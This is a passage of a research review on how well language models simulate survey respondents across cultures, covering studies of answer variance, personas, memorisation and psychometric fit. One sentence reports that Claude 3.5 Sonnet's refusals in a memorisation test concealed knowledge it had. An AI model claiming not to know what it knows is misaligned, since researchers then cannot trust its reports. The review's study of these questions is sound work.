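The lack of variety in GPT-4's answers comes at least partly from post-training. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, published in September 2026, followed one model through successive stages of training. At each stage the model had to predict how real people in 12 countries had answered six World Values Survey questions, 10,000 answers in all. It received a profile of about 60 words for each person, with age, sex, country, religion and a summary of their values. The main measure is the share of the human spread that the model keeps:

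σᵣ = σ(model) / σ(people)

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers to one question in one country. A value of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's.

| Training stage | Correct answers | σᵣ, five Western countries | σᵣ, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B after pre-training | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example instructions (Tulu 3) | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
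| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The first stage of post-training halved the overall spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also created a gap between Western and other countries. Fine-tuning on 15 other questions from the same survey made the model more accurate but widened this gap. In Nigeria, the fine-tuned model kept only 11% of the human spread.

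A score of 1 is the wrong target for a model that gives the most likely answer for each profile, because people with identical profiles often disagree and the model would give them all the same answer. Ziaei estimates that even an ideal predictor with these profiles would keep only about 0.31 of the spread. By that standard, the fine-tuned model exaggerates the differences between people with different profiles in Western countries, where it keeps 0.70 to 0.87. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya it falls below 0.31, so it misses differences that the profiles could have predicted. The pre-trained model's answers varied more than people's but were no more accurate than the other models' answers.

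σᵣ measures disagreement within a country, although the paper's subtitle is about cross-cultural variance. Differences between countries can also disappear from the models' answers. One question asked whether a man may be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The fine-tuned model and GPT-4o both answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. The real average is 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria.

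GPT-4o could still produce other answers. When Ziaei had it state a distribution of answers and then drew from that distribution, the spread on this question returned. Exact matches fell by 12 percentage points, as expected when most people choose 1 and the model no longer always does. Training seems to have taught the model which answer is acceptable in the first person, and this can hide the distribution it would give for a population.

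Simple remedies did little to make the answers more varied. Raising the temperature of the fine-tuned model from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of its answers. Ziaei also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward for each answer equal to its frequency among people in the relevant country. The spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21, because this reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer.

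In the same experiment, always giving the most common answer in each country, regardless of the rest of the profile, would have been right 63.2% of the time. The best of the 16 models reached 57.9%, and the best without survey fine-tuning, GPT-4o, reached 52.8%. The comparison slightly favours the simple rule, because Ziaei took the most common answers from the same data used to test it. Still, anyone with the survey's published tables could have applied such a rule. The models did not reproduce those tables well, and the personal details did not help them enough to make up for it.

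### Personas built from survey answers

Naming a country may be a poor way to get a model to express its people's values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) gave models short descriptions of real people's values instead. Each description was based on a respondent's answer to one of the World Values Survey questions behind the map of world cultures that Greco and colleagues used. A model then answered other questions from the survey as each of these people, and the researchers averaged its answers for each country. They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, on 35 questions in ten countries.

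For most combinations of model and country, these value personas predicted national averages better than prompts with only a country or with demographic details. The improvement was largest for countries that the models otherwise represented poorly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality helped value personas only a little, whereas it helped demographic personas a lot. This is some evidence against simple recall of national figures, because a model would need the person's nationality to look up the right average, and the predictions were nearly as accurate without it.

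The method needs answers from real people in the country, and much of its accuracy may come from those answers rather than from anything the model knows about Ghana. As with Greco and colleagues' profiles, some personas also nearly contain the answer, because the map covers religion and one test question asks how important religion is in the person's life. Abels and colleagues compared their method only with other prompts, so it is unclear whether the model adds anything to what an ordinary statistical regression could predict from the same answers. They also caution that the map's associations may be unusually easy for models to reproduce because the map is so widely studied.

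Even the value personas varied less than people do. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k, rₖ is the option's number on the scale, T is the temperature, and qₖ is the corrected probability. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The researcher chooses β to keep the average unchanged.

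Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 4%, 90%, 5% and 1%, for an average of 2.03. Setting T = 3 changes these to about 18%, 51%, 19% and 11%, and raises the average to 2.24. A β of about −0.29 then changes them to 25%, 53%, 15% and 7%, and returns the average to 2.03.

The corrected answers varied about as much as human ones. But the extra variety comes from a formula whose temperature the researchers fitted to human answers on other questions, so it doesn't show that the model has learned why Ghanaians disagree with each other.

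### People's own values, or what they think others value?

Surveys such as the World Values Survey mostly ask people about themselves, but much of what people write about a culture describes what everybody there supposedly believes. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues collected both kinds of information in a dataset called Re³Culture, published in October 2026. For the dataset, 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire and Hofstede's questionnaire twice, once with their own values and once with those they saw as widely accepted in their culture. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same.

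Yao and colleagues gave the questionnaires to 14 existing models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and to 22 versions of a Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on data about particular countries. In nearly every culture, the simulated answers were closer to people's view of their culture than to those people's own values.

This is unsurprising for one of the prompts, which asked for values "widely shared" in the culture. But the imbalance remained when another prompt gave the model a participant's demographic profile and asked for that person's own view. The simulations were also closer to adults under 45 than to older people, a difference that should be examined separately.

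This result is hard to explain by recall of survey averages. Schwartz's questionnaire normally records what people say about themselves, so a model that had memorised Koreans' answers would reproduce their self-descriptions. A model that had learned from novels, travel guides and newspaper columns what Koreans are supposed to value would come closer to the participants' descriptions of their culture. It would be making inferences about Koreans as a group, which is similar to what the participants do when they describe their own culture.

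The participants are not a representative sample of their countries. They also answered everyday dilemmas from both a personal and a cultural point of view, and the procedure may have exaggerated the difference between the two sets of answers. Reviewers flagged participants whose personal and cultural answers were too often alike, and asked for revisions when more than 80% were similar. This rule didn't apply to the questionnaires, which supply the main comparison with the models.

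Telling models to play a member of a culture brought the leading ones closer to people's questionnaire scores on Hofstede's dimensions, but it didn't consistently improve the match when people and models ranked the values that mattered in a concrete situation.

### What happens inside the model

These experiments all infer what a model knows from what it writes. In *The Culture Within* (October 2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues also looked at the internal activity of three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B). With another model's help, they wrote 9,261 everyday situations based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, a public website. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a present, which by custom the host should set aside to open later.

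When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' advice fitted customs in English-speaking countries much better than those elsewhere. Arif and colleagues found the same default in the models' internal activity by comparing the numbers that represent the prompt with and without a country's name. Naming the United States changed these numbers least in all three models. The more a country's name changed them, the more it improved the advice for that country (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). Countries with similar World Values Survey results also had somewhat similar representations (correlations of 0.28 to 0.52). This match is far too loose for the representations to be a copy of the survey, but a model could know many of the survey's results without representing similar countries similarly.

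The models also identified the right custom more often than they applied it. With only the country named, they picked the right one of two options in 76% to 87% of cases, but the advice they wrote followed the custom in only 58% to 75%.

Arif and colleagues then added a false statement to the prompt, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of written advice that followed the real custom fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, lower than when the prompt named no country.

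A wrong answer could mean that the model had never known the custom, or that it knew the custom and followed the prompt anyway. To find out which, the researchers blocked the connections through which the model reads the false statement while it writes its answer. They did this for Llama and Gemma, whose design allows it. When Llama had given the right advice from the country's name alone, it kept to that advice 26% of the time after the false statement, and 89% of the time with the statement blocked. For Gemma, the figure rose from 18% to 86%. Blocking the statement helped much less when the models hadn't known the custom. So the false statement had usually overridden knowledge the model still had.

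Persona prompts for synthetic respondents are full of statements about people and their cultures. If a researcher's profile contains a false cliché, the model will probably act on it even if it would otherwise answer correctly. How the prompt presents the claim makes a large difference. The models gave the right advice in only 5% to 8% of cases when the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, but in 43% to 91% when the user expressed slight doubt about it.

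The experiment doesn't show whether a model learned a custom from the Cultural Atlas or from many scattered remarks, so it leaves open how much of this knowledge is recall. It does show that knowing more about countries won't stop false statements from misleading a model. After Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct advice for 67 countries, the models gave better advice when the prompt named only the country, but false statements misled them more often than before. They resisted such statements in about 85% to 93% of cases only after the training also included examples of correcting a false custom, and the improvement carried over to eight countries left out of the training.

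## Do simulated respondents answer like individuals or like group summaries?

A model that can correctly describe what hosts in Indonesia do with a birthday present has information about Indonesians in general. Surveys also show how much people within a country disagree and which of their opinions tend to go together. A model that had only summary information about groups could get the averages right but these patterns wrong, in ways that simple arithmetic predicts.

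### What group summaries would leave behind

The variance of people's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + average variance within groups

In an invented example, two groups of equal size rate their trust in banks from 0 to 10. Their averages are 5.5 and 4.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 2. Each group's average is 0.5 away from the overall average of 5, so the variance between groups is 0.25. The variance within groups is 4, for a total of 4.25. Group membership therefore accounts for 0.25/4.25, or about 6%, of the variance. Statisticians call this share eta squared (η²).

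A model that answers for each person with their group's average gets both group averages exactly right. But the standard deviation of its answers is 0.5, compared with 2.06 for the real people's answers, and group membership accounts for all the variation in the model's answers. Its answers correlate with the real individuals' answers at about 0.24 (the square root of 0.06), which is the highest correlation possible for predictions based only on a person's group.

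Real models show similar symptoms. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of "digital twins", language models that use detailed information about a real person to answer as that person. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was 0.20. The distortions included stereotyping and too little individuality. People don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect twin's correlation would be below 1, but 0.20 is low for a model given much more information about someone than just their group.

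These symptoms can have other causes. Ziaei found that the first stage of post-training halved the spread of a model's answers, so narrow answers may reflect how developers trained the model to respond rather than what it learned about people. The task can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement. A model that has to predict one person's answer will be right most often if it always predicts "agree" for conservatives and "disagree" for liberals. Its predictions would then show a 100-point difference between the groups instead of a 10-point one, even if its estimates of the percentages were exact. Weak prediction of individuals may simply mean that the profile contains too little information. If it leaves out the theft that made the Leipzig nurse wary, no simulation can take the theft into account.

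*LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises an experiment on how much a model's learned knowledge contributes to uniform answers. Researchers applied "unlearning", extra training meant to erase some of what a model has learned, to Llama 3. Before unlearning, the model matched the most common answer exactly in 92% of cases and scored 0% on a measure of answers in the tails of the distribution, where real respondents scored 44%. After unlearning, the two figures were 24% and 97% with one method, and 37% and 98% with another. The original knowledge evidently helped to keep the answers uniform. But the new tail scores were so far above the human score that unlearning may have scrambled the model's answers instead of uncovering a realistic variety of people.

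### Four models against a lookup table

If models rely on group summaries, they should be compared with an actual group summary. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (July 2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng used a lookup table as their demographic baseline. For any question and set of demographic details, the table returns the most common answer among real people with those details, or among a broader group if it has no match. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

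The test covered ten questions from the US General Social Survey, from 2016 to 2024, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries, with about 100 respondents per question. The profiles for the American survey gave age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. Those for the World Values Survey gave age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country. One prompt asked for the person's answer, with these results:

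| Correct answers, single-answer prompt | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |

A second prompt asked for the probability of each answer, and the most probable one counted as the prediction. With this prompt, Sonnet came within 0.1 points of the table on the American survey, but on the World Values Survey, Sonnet and the larger Llama were still 11 and 12 points behind it.

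The near-tie on the American questions means that the models added nothing to what a table of group answers could provide. It is only weak evidence against the models, though, because seven facts about a person leave most of what shapes an opinion unknown. Even a regression trained on thousands of real answers got only 62.2% right.

The World Values Survey result is harder to excuse, and is also evidence against recall. A model that had memorised and used the survey's national results could have given each country's most common answer, which would probably have brought it much closer to the table. Ziaei's models also did worse than such a rule. Chen and colleagues argue that memorisation would help a model predict overall distributions but not individuals' answers. That is too strong, because knowing each country's published results would help it predict individuals' answers too.

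Counting only exact matches exaggerates the gap between the models and the lookup table, since many of these questions have ten-point scales. Llama 3.3 70B's exact-match rate was 14 percentage points lower than the table's, but its average error was only slightly larger, at 1.83 scale points compared with 1.74. The table still had a smaller average error than all four models.

The models did much better with whole populations, so a researcher who checked only those results would have concluded that the simulation worked. Chen and colleagues compared the models' and people's distributions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. With the probability prompt, the divergence was only 0.011 to 0.023 on the American survey, and about 0.04 on the World Values Survey for Sonnet and the larger Llama.

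### Overdrawn groups

Chen and colleagues also subtracted people's η² from the models' to see whether group membership predicts the models' answers too strongly. The difference was positive for all four models in both surveys. In one case, political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to 67% in a model's answers. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On gender roles, political views accounted for about 10% of the variation among real people and 60% to 69% among simulated people. Suchecki and Florès found the same tendency in simulated Europeans, though it was much less extreme.

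A model does worse on this measure when it gives the most likely answer. The lookup table would also do badly, because it gives everyone with the same profile the same answer, yet it predicted individuals better than any of the models. A high η² under the single-answer prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model represents groups as caricatures.

The models also got the direction of group differences wrong, which their habit of choosing likely answers doesn't explain so easily. For each question and demographic attribute, Chen and colleagues looked for the group with the most people at the high end of the scale. Sonnet picked the wrong group in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. Some of these errors are unimportant, because when real groups hardly differ, which comes first is almost a matter of chance. In others, the simulation produced large differences that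 don't exist in reality. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points in reality and by 74 in the simulation.

More capable models were not more realistic. With the probability prompt, Sonnet exaggerated the importance of group membership more than the smaller Haiku did in both surveys. Sonnet's answers also depended on irrelevant details such as the order of the answer options. When Chen and colleagues reversed that order in the American survey, about 10% of Sonnet's predictions changed, compared with 1% when they repeated the same prompt.

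*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a September 2026 Pew Research Center report by Smith and five colleagues, also found that synthetic surveys with digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Both errors would follow if the model chose the most likely answer for each profile, because an 80% majority would become unanimous and two groups on either side of 50% would move far apart.

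Pew Research Center had already described this pattern, based on its own and others' research, in a question-and-answer page about its polling. Estimates from AI stereotyped groups, understated disagreement and represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones. The last problem is separate, because reliance on group summaries doesn't explain why a model would summarize one party worse than the other.

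Simulated groups can also be too similar to each other. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the polling company's fourth attempt to reproduce its own surveys, using the strongest synthetic method it could build. The simulated groups' answers moved towards an even split, the opposite of what Pew and Chen and colleagues observed. The method came close to the overall results on prominent political questions that pollsters ask often, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

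Better accuracy on familiar questions would be expected if the model had learned from published polls, but it does not prove recall. The most prominent questions also tend to divide Americans along party lines, so a model that is given a person's party can infer many of the answers. Whether models exaggerate or understate differences between groups appears to depend on the method, so a model may infer answers from group membership without exaggerating those differences.

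### Thirty-seven models as Lithuanian employees

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) examined how the answers across a whole questionnaire relate to one another. The human data came from Šarkauskaitė's master's thesis, for which 263 employees of Lithuanian companies filled in a 68-item questionnaire in March and April 2020, during the country's first lockdown. The items covered attitudes to change, involvement in changes at work, engagement with the job and the employees' view of their own performance.

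The 37 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 open models. Each model answered in Lithuanian as the same 100 employees. Each employee's profile contained 11 facts, such as sex, age, education, whether the person was a manager, company size and how much the company was changing, but none of the employee's answers to the 68 items.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five comparisons into a Psychometric Similarity Score (PSS):

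PSS = 0.25·D + 0.25·C + 0.20·R + 0.20·M + 0.10·G

D is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and human answer distributions for each item. C is the correlation between the simulated and human data in how strongly each pair of items is correlated. R is 1 minus the difference between the two datasets in Cronbach's α, a measure of how consistently people answer items on the same scale. G is the share of group differences that have the right direction, multiplied by a term that falls when the differences are too large or too small on average.

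M measures how closely a simulation reproduces a chain of associations called mediation. Employees with more positive attitudes to change were more engaged in their work, and more engaged employees rated their performance higher. An increase of one standard deviation in attitudes was associated with an increase of 0.42 standard deviations in engagement. With attitudes held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in engagement was associated with an increase of 0.39 standard deviations in self-rated performance. The product of these two numbers, 0.16, is the "indirect effect" of attitudes on performance through engagement. M is 1 if a simulation reproduces this effect exactly, and falls to 0 if the simulation is off by 0.5 or more.

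For comparison, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also generated artificial respondents without a language model. They used a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, which roughly reproduces how often people choose each answer and how strongly the items are correlated. They fitted it to the answers of the 163 employees whom the language models did not play. They also scored the real answers of the other 100 to see what a perfect simulation of those people would achieve.

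| | Real answers of the 100 employees | Copula fitted to the other 163 | MiniMax M3, the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, distribution of answers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| C, correlations between items | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| R, consistency | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| M, indirect effect | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| G, group differences | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| PSS | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The best of the 37 language models, MiniMax M3, thus did about as well as a statistical procedure that uses no knowledge of work, Lithuania or people. Even this result overstates the model's accuracy. It reproduced the indirect effect almost exactly, while the employees' own answers scored only 0.71, because 100 people are too few to measure such an effect precisely. MiniMax M3's closer match to the full sample was therefore partly luck. If M is left out and the remaining weights are rescaled, the real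 answers score 0.93, the copula 0.85 and MiniMax M3 0.77. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came last with 0.59 because it scored 0 on M, rises to 0.73.

The comparison is also unfair to the language models because only the copula had 163 people's answers to the same questionnaire. Coming close without such data is somewhat impressive, but it isn't evidence that the models simulate individual people, because the PSS never compares an employee's simulated answers with that employee's real ones. The copula reached 0.82 without using the profiles. If a language model shuffled its answers among the employees, giving the shop manager's to the accountant and the accountant's to an engineer, only G, which has a weight of 10%, would change.

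The full profile raised the PSS by an average of 0.18 compared with no profile, though some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, hardly benefited. More information didn't always help. Sex and age alone gave an average of 0.67, adding education and managerial role lowered it to 0.61, and the full profile raised it to 0.70. Part of the benefit may come from having varied prompts, regardless of what the profiles say. A model tends to give similar answers when it receives the same prompt 100 times, and without variation the correlations between items are mostly noise.

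When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same 11 facts to a copula, its score on people it had not been fitted to did not improve. They conclude that the profile adds nothing measurable. That conclusion depends on the weights in the score, because the copula estimated group differences much more accurately with profiles (G = 0.77) than without them (G = 0.38).

### Too little spread, and what it does to other measures

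The simulated employees' answers varied much less than the real employees' answers. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers to an item was 55% of the human figure on the performance items and 47% on the engagement items. The models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the middle 17 points more often, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the full scale.

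The same tendency might explain why Chen and colleagues' models rarely gave the exact answer on the World Values Survey's ten-point scales but were not far off on average. If many people answer 10 and a model answers 8 for each of them, it is wrong every time, but only by two points.

Averaging across models made the problem worse. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models for each employee, the PSS fell to 0.56, lower than for any single model. The models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging left those shared errors in place and mostly removed the remaining variation between employees.

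Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a simple classifier to tell simulated respondents from real ones. The median AUC for the 37 models was 0.99 and the lowest 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5, so the classifier could identify nearly every simulated respondent. It could not do this with respondents from a copula (0.39). The copula had an advantage because it was fitted to all 263 employees, but the language models' respondents were still clearly distinguishable from real ones. The AUC doesn't show which differences the classifier used. A group of real people who avoided the ends of the scale would also stand out, and that would not mean they lacked individuality.

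Unlike Chen and colleagues' models, the models Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested did not exaggerate group differences on average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact in each profile and had the models answer again. Changing an ordinary employee to a manager, or the reverse, moved the scores by 0.49 human standard deviations, and real managers differed from other employees by 0.46. Changing the level of education moved the scores by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, although the human figure depends on only 15 people with secondary education. Changing the person's sex moved the scores by only 0.06, which is close to correct because men and women did not clearly differ in the human data.

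Some models exaggerated more than the averages suggest. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite moved the scores by 0.98 standard deviations when the managerial role changed, twice the real difference. But the two studies conflict less than they seem, because η² rises when people within a group become more alike, even if the difference between groups stays the same. A third of the Lithuanian employees were managers, so a difference of 0.46 standard deviations accounts for about 4% of the variation. If the spread within both groups were halved, the same difference would account for about 16%. Some of the stereotyping that Chen and colleagues measured could therefore be a lack of variety within groups. The results may also differ because there are fewer clichés about managers than about conservatives or foreigners.

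### Why links between answers are a stricter test

A questionnaire with 68 items has 68 averages but 68 × 67 / 2 = 2,278 correlations between pairs of items. Survey reports print the averages, often broken down by age or region, but seldom more than a few correlations. A model can therefore recall averages much more easily than correlations. A model that answers only from stored averages also produces no correlations within a group, as with model A in the Northland example.

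Correlations between answers don't prove simulation either. A model can infer that people who feel energetic at work also tend to be enthusiastic about their jobs because the two statements have similar meanings, without representing how individuals differ. All 37 models grouped the items about engagement together. Weak correlations are harder to get right when people distinguish between two things that sound alike.

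The models did badly when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked whether related scales in the same questionnaire, such as vigour and dedication, remained distinguishable. A common rule of thumb treats two scales as too similar if their estimated correlation exceeds 0.85. By that rule, 33% of the pairs were too similar in the human data, compared with an average of 67% in the simulated data. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance was also too strong. It was 0.16 in the human data, but 0.42 for the median model and between 0.69 and 1.19 for five models. The C component of the PSS doesn't detect such errors because it compares only the pattern of the correlations. If a model made every correlation twice as strong as in people, its C would still be 1.

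Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that a model takes a general direction, such as "hardworking", from a profile and applies it to everything, but they did not test this. Another untested possibility is that the models have learned the theory from publications on work psychology, which explain at length why engaged employees perform better but say less about how many engaged employees perform no better than their colleagues. A model that answered according to the theory would produce the right links but make them too strong.

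The models also produced links that the human data do not support. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė selected seven chains of three variables that had no detectable indirect effect among the employees. When they pooled the answers of all the models, four of the seven chains had a statistically significant indirect effect. This is weak evidence on its own, because the pooled sample was far larger than the human sample of 263 and could reveal real effects too small to detect there. The results for single models are more convincing, because each model had only about 100 simulated respondents. The median was two significant effects out of seven, and GPT-5.4 mini had six, compared with about 0.35 expected by chance.

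Such errors matter as soon as somebody uses simulated data to predict real people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, once with each model's simulated employees and once with 70% of the real ones. They tested every version on the remaining 30%, using

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is an employee's real score, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average score of the people in the test. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone. The regression fitted to real people reached 0.28. Those fitted to simulated people averaged −0.14, worse than predicting the average. Four did as well as the human version, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.30, but MiniMax M3, the model with the highest PSS, scored −0.24.

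A negative R² can come from wrong links or from a wrong overall level. The models' answers were on average about half a point lower on the scale than people's, which could make a regression do worse than predicting the average even if its links were right. Either way, the model with the best similarity score would have been a bad choice for this purpose.

The measure itself can also make similarity look high. Psychologists often compare how items group together in two datasets using Tucker's φ, which is 1 if the grouping is identical. On the engagement questionnaire, the models averaged 0.86. But when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels, which removed any real correspondence, φ still averaged 0.76. Ten of the 37 models scored no higher than shuffled labels could by chance. On the performance questionnaire, the models averaged 0.83, compared with only 0.37 after shuffling,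 and all 30 models with a usable result scored clearly better than chance.

### Did the models remember the Lithuanian questionnaire?

The questionnaires in this study were publicly available in English or Dutch and in Lithuanian translation, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether the models had memorized the items. The models had to produce an item from its number, as in Han and colleagues' first task, or from the item before it. An item counted as recalled if the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the original, was at most 30% after adjusting for length.

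The highest recall rate was 4.7%, for Qwen 3.5 397B, and 22 of the 37 models recalled nothing. The rank correlation between recall and PSS across all the models was −0.04. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that word-for-word memory of the items did not drive the scores. This seems right, though the correlation adds little evidence because recall hardly varied between models.

The test could have missed some knowledge of the items. The GPT-5.4 and Claude models mostly replied that they did not know, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals in Han and colleagues' test had hidden considerable knowledge. GLM-5.1 began to list items from the performance questionnaire in English while reasoning about the Lithuanian version. A model could use its knowledge of the English items to interpret the Lithuanian ones, and a test of Lithuanian wording would not detect this.

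The test also didn't check whether the models knew the results. A model might be unable to quote any items and still know from the thesis, or from studies in other countries, that managers are more engaged than their staff and that engagement is correlated with performance. The models are unlikely to have recalled the thesis itself, since its indirect effect was 0.16 and theirs was typically 0.42. They may still have known the general findings, which would explain why they nearly always got the direction of the difference between managers and other employees right. But they could not have learned from those findings how much two managers differ from each other.

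## What happens when familiar questions are reworded, disguised or replaced?

Researchers can test whether a model is recalling a text by changing the question and comparing the answers. To recall the text, the model needs a cue in the prompt, such as a well-known phrase or the name of a country. If researchers remove the cue but keep the meaning, a recalled answer should get worse, while an answer the model works out from the meaning should stay the same.

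Different changes block different kinds of memory. A paraphrase, such as "How much faith do you have in people you've never met?", blocks only memory of the item's wording. A model that has memorized that 34% of Germans trust strangers can still use the figure. A new setting, such as leaving a suitcase with a stranger, also removes the topic's usual vocabulary. Describing Germany without naming it makes it harder for the model to use facts it learned under that name. Altered instructions change the correct answer to a familiar-looking question, so a model that repeats a memorized answer gets it wrong. A novel item has no published results, though similar items may have them.

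### A trolley problem in the sky

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers have discussed it for decades, so it almost certainly appears in every model's training data. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models three versions of it. The models judged whether diverting the trolley is morally permissible in one version, chose whether to divert it in another, and faced the same choice in a story about an aircraft about to crash in the third. Each model gave 750 answers while playing men and women with names typical of five ethnic groups. The table shows how often five of the models favoured intervening.

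| Model | Diverting the trolley is permissible | Would divert the trolley | Would act in the aircraft version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Aya-23 35B | 3% | 30% | 100% |

Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B gave the same answer to all three versions, and Schelb and colleagues call the models' behaviour largely inconsistent. But a person can think that diverting the trolley is permissible and still refuse to do it without being inconsistent. The reverse is harder to defend. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, always diverted the trolley but usually called this impermissible.

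The two versions that ask for a choice give a cleaner comparison because only the setting differs. Seven of the 15 models acted more often in the aircraft version than in the trolley version, and four answered both identically. If the models had merely memorised that one should divert the trolley, most of them should have acted less often in the aircraft version, but only four did.

Schelb and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. People may feel differently about a pilot than about a bystander at a switch, in which case a model that changed its answer could be right. A stable answer is also weak evidence of understanding, because a model biased toward one option would be stable too. In another of their experiments, reversing the answer options on a depression questionnaire moved GPT-4o mini and Llama into a different severity category.

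### Data tables without their labels

Silvestri, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models*, removed meaningful labels from well-known data files. They hid 20% of the values in each record and gave five open models five options for each hidden value, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then repeated the test with two altered versions of each file. One kept the labels but contained made-up rows, with the value in each column drawn separately from the real file. The other contained the real rows, but codes such as "c01" replaced the categories. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen 32B:

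| Correct values | Original file | Made-up rows, labels kept | Real rows, labels coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (work and earnings) | 73% | 57% | 13% |
| Titanic passengers | 42% | 27% | 9% |
| Credit card clients | 78% | 38% | 69% |

On Adult Income, the five models scored 24% to 73% with the original file and 13% to 27% with coded labels. Silvestri and colleagues conclude that the models remember what such data mean but not the data themselves. In a second test, where the models had to pick the genuine record out of five, they scored only 7% to 36% on these three files.

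The credit card file doesn't fit the claim that accuracy falls to near chance without meaningful labels. Coding the categories left the numbers in the file unchanged, and a client's financial figures probably help predict one another. Accuracy fell much further when the made-up rows broke the connections between columns, which suggests the model was inferring the hidden value from the rest of the row.

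The 57% on made-up Adult Income rows is odd, because the other columns in those rows contain no information about the hidden value. The model may have picked the most common option. If the wrong options had to differ from the right one, the right one would often be the most common of the five. Anyone who knows a little about American workers could then spot it, unless the labels were coded.

The codes prevented the models from using ordinary knowledge as well as any cue to the file, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the models had memorised anything. The same would happen in a value test if a researcher replaced "Germany" with "Country 7". A useful disguise has to hide the name but keep the information a person would need to make a sensible guess.

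### Free answers instead of options

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) varied how models could answer. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 played a married, well-educated man of 52 from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. They answered ten World Values Survey questions and Hofstede's 24 items in four formats: the original options, the options in reverse order, a free answer that had to take a clear stance, and a free answer that did not have to. GPT-4o converted the free answers into points on the original scales. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these conversions and found about 96% correct.

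For survey questions with ordered options, the score gives partial credit for near misses:

S = (1/N) Σ ( 1 − |y′ᵢ − yᵢ| / (qᵢ − 1) )

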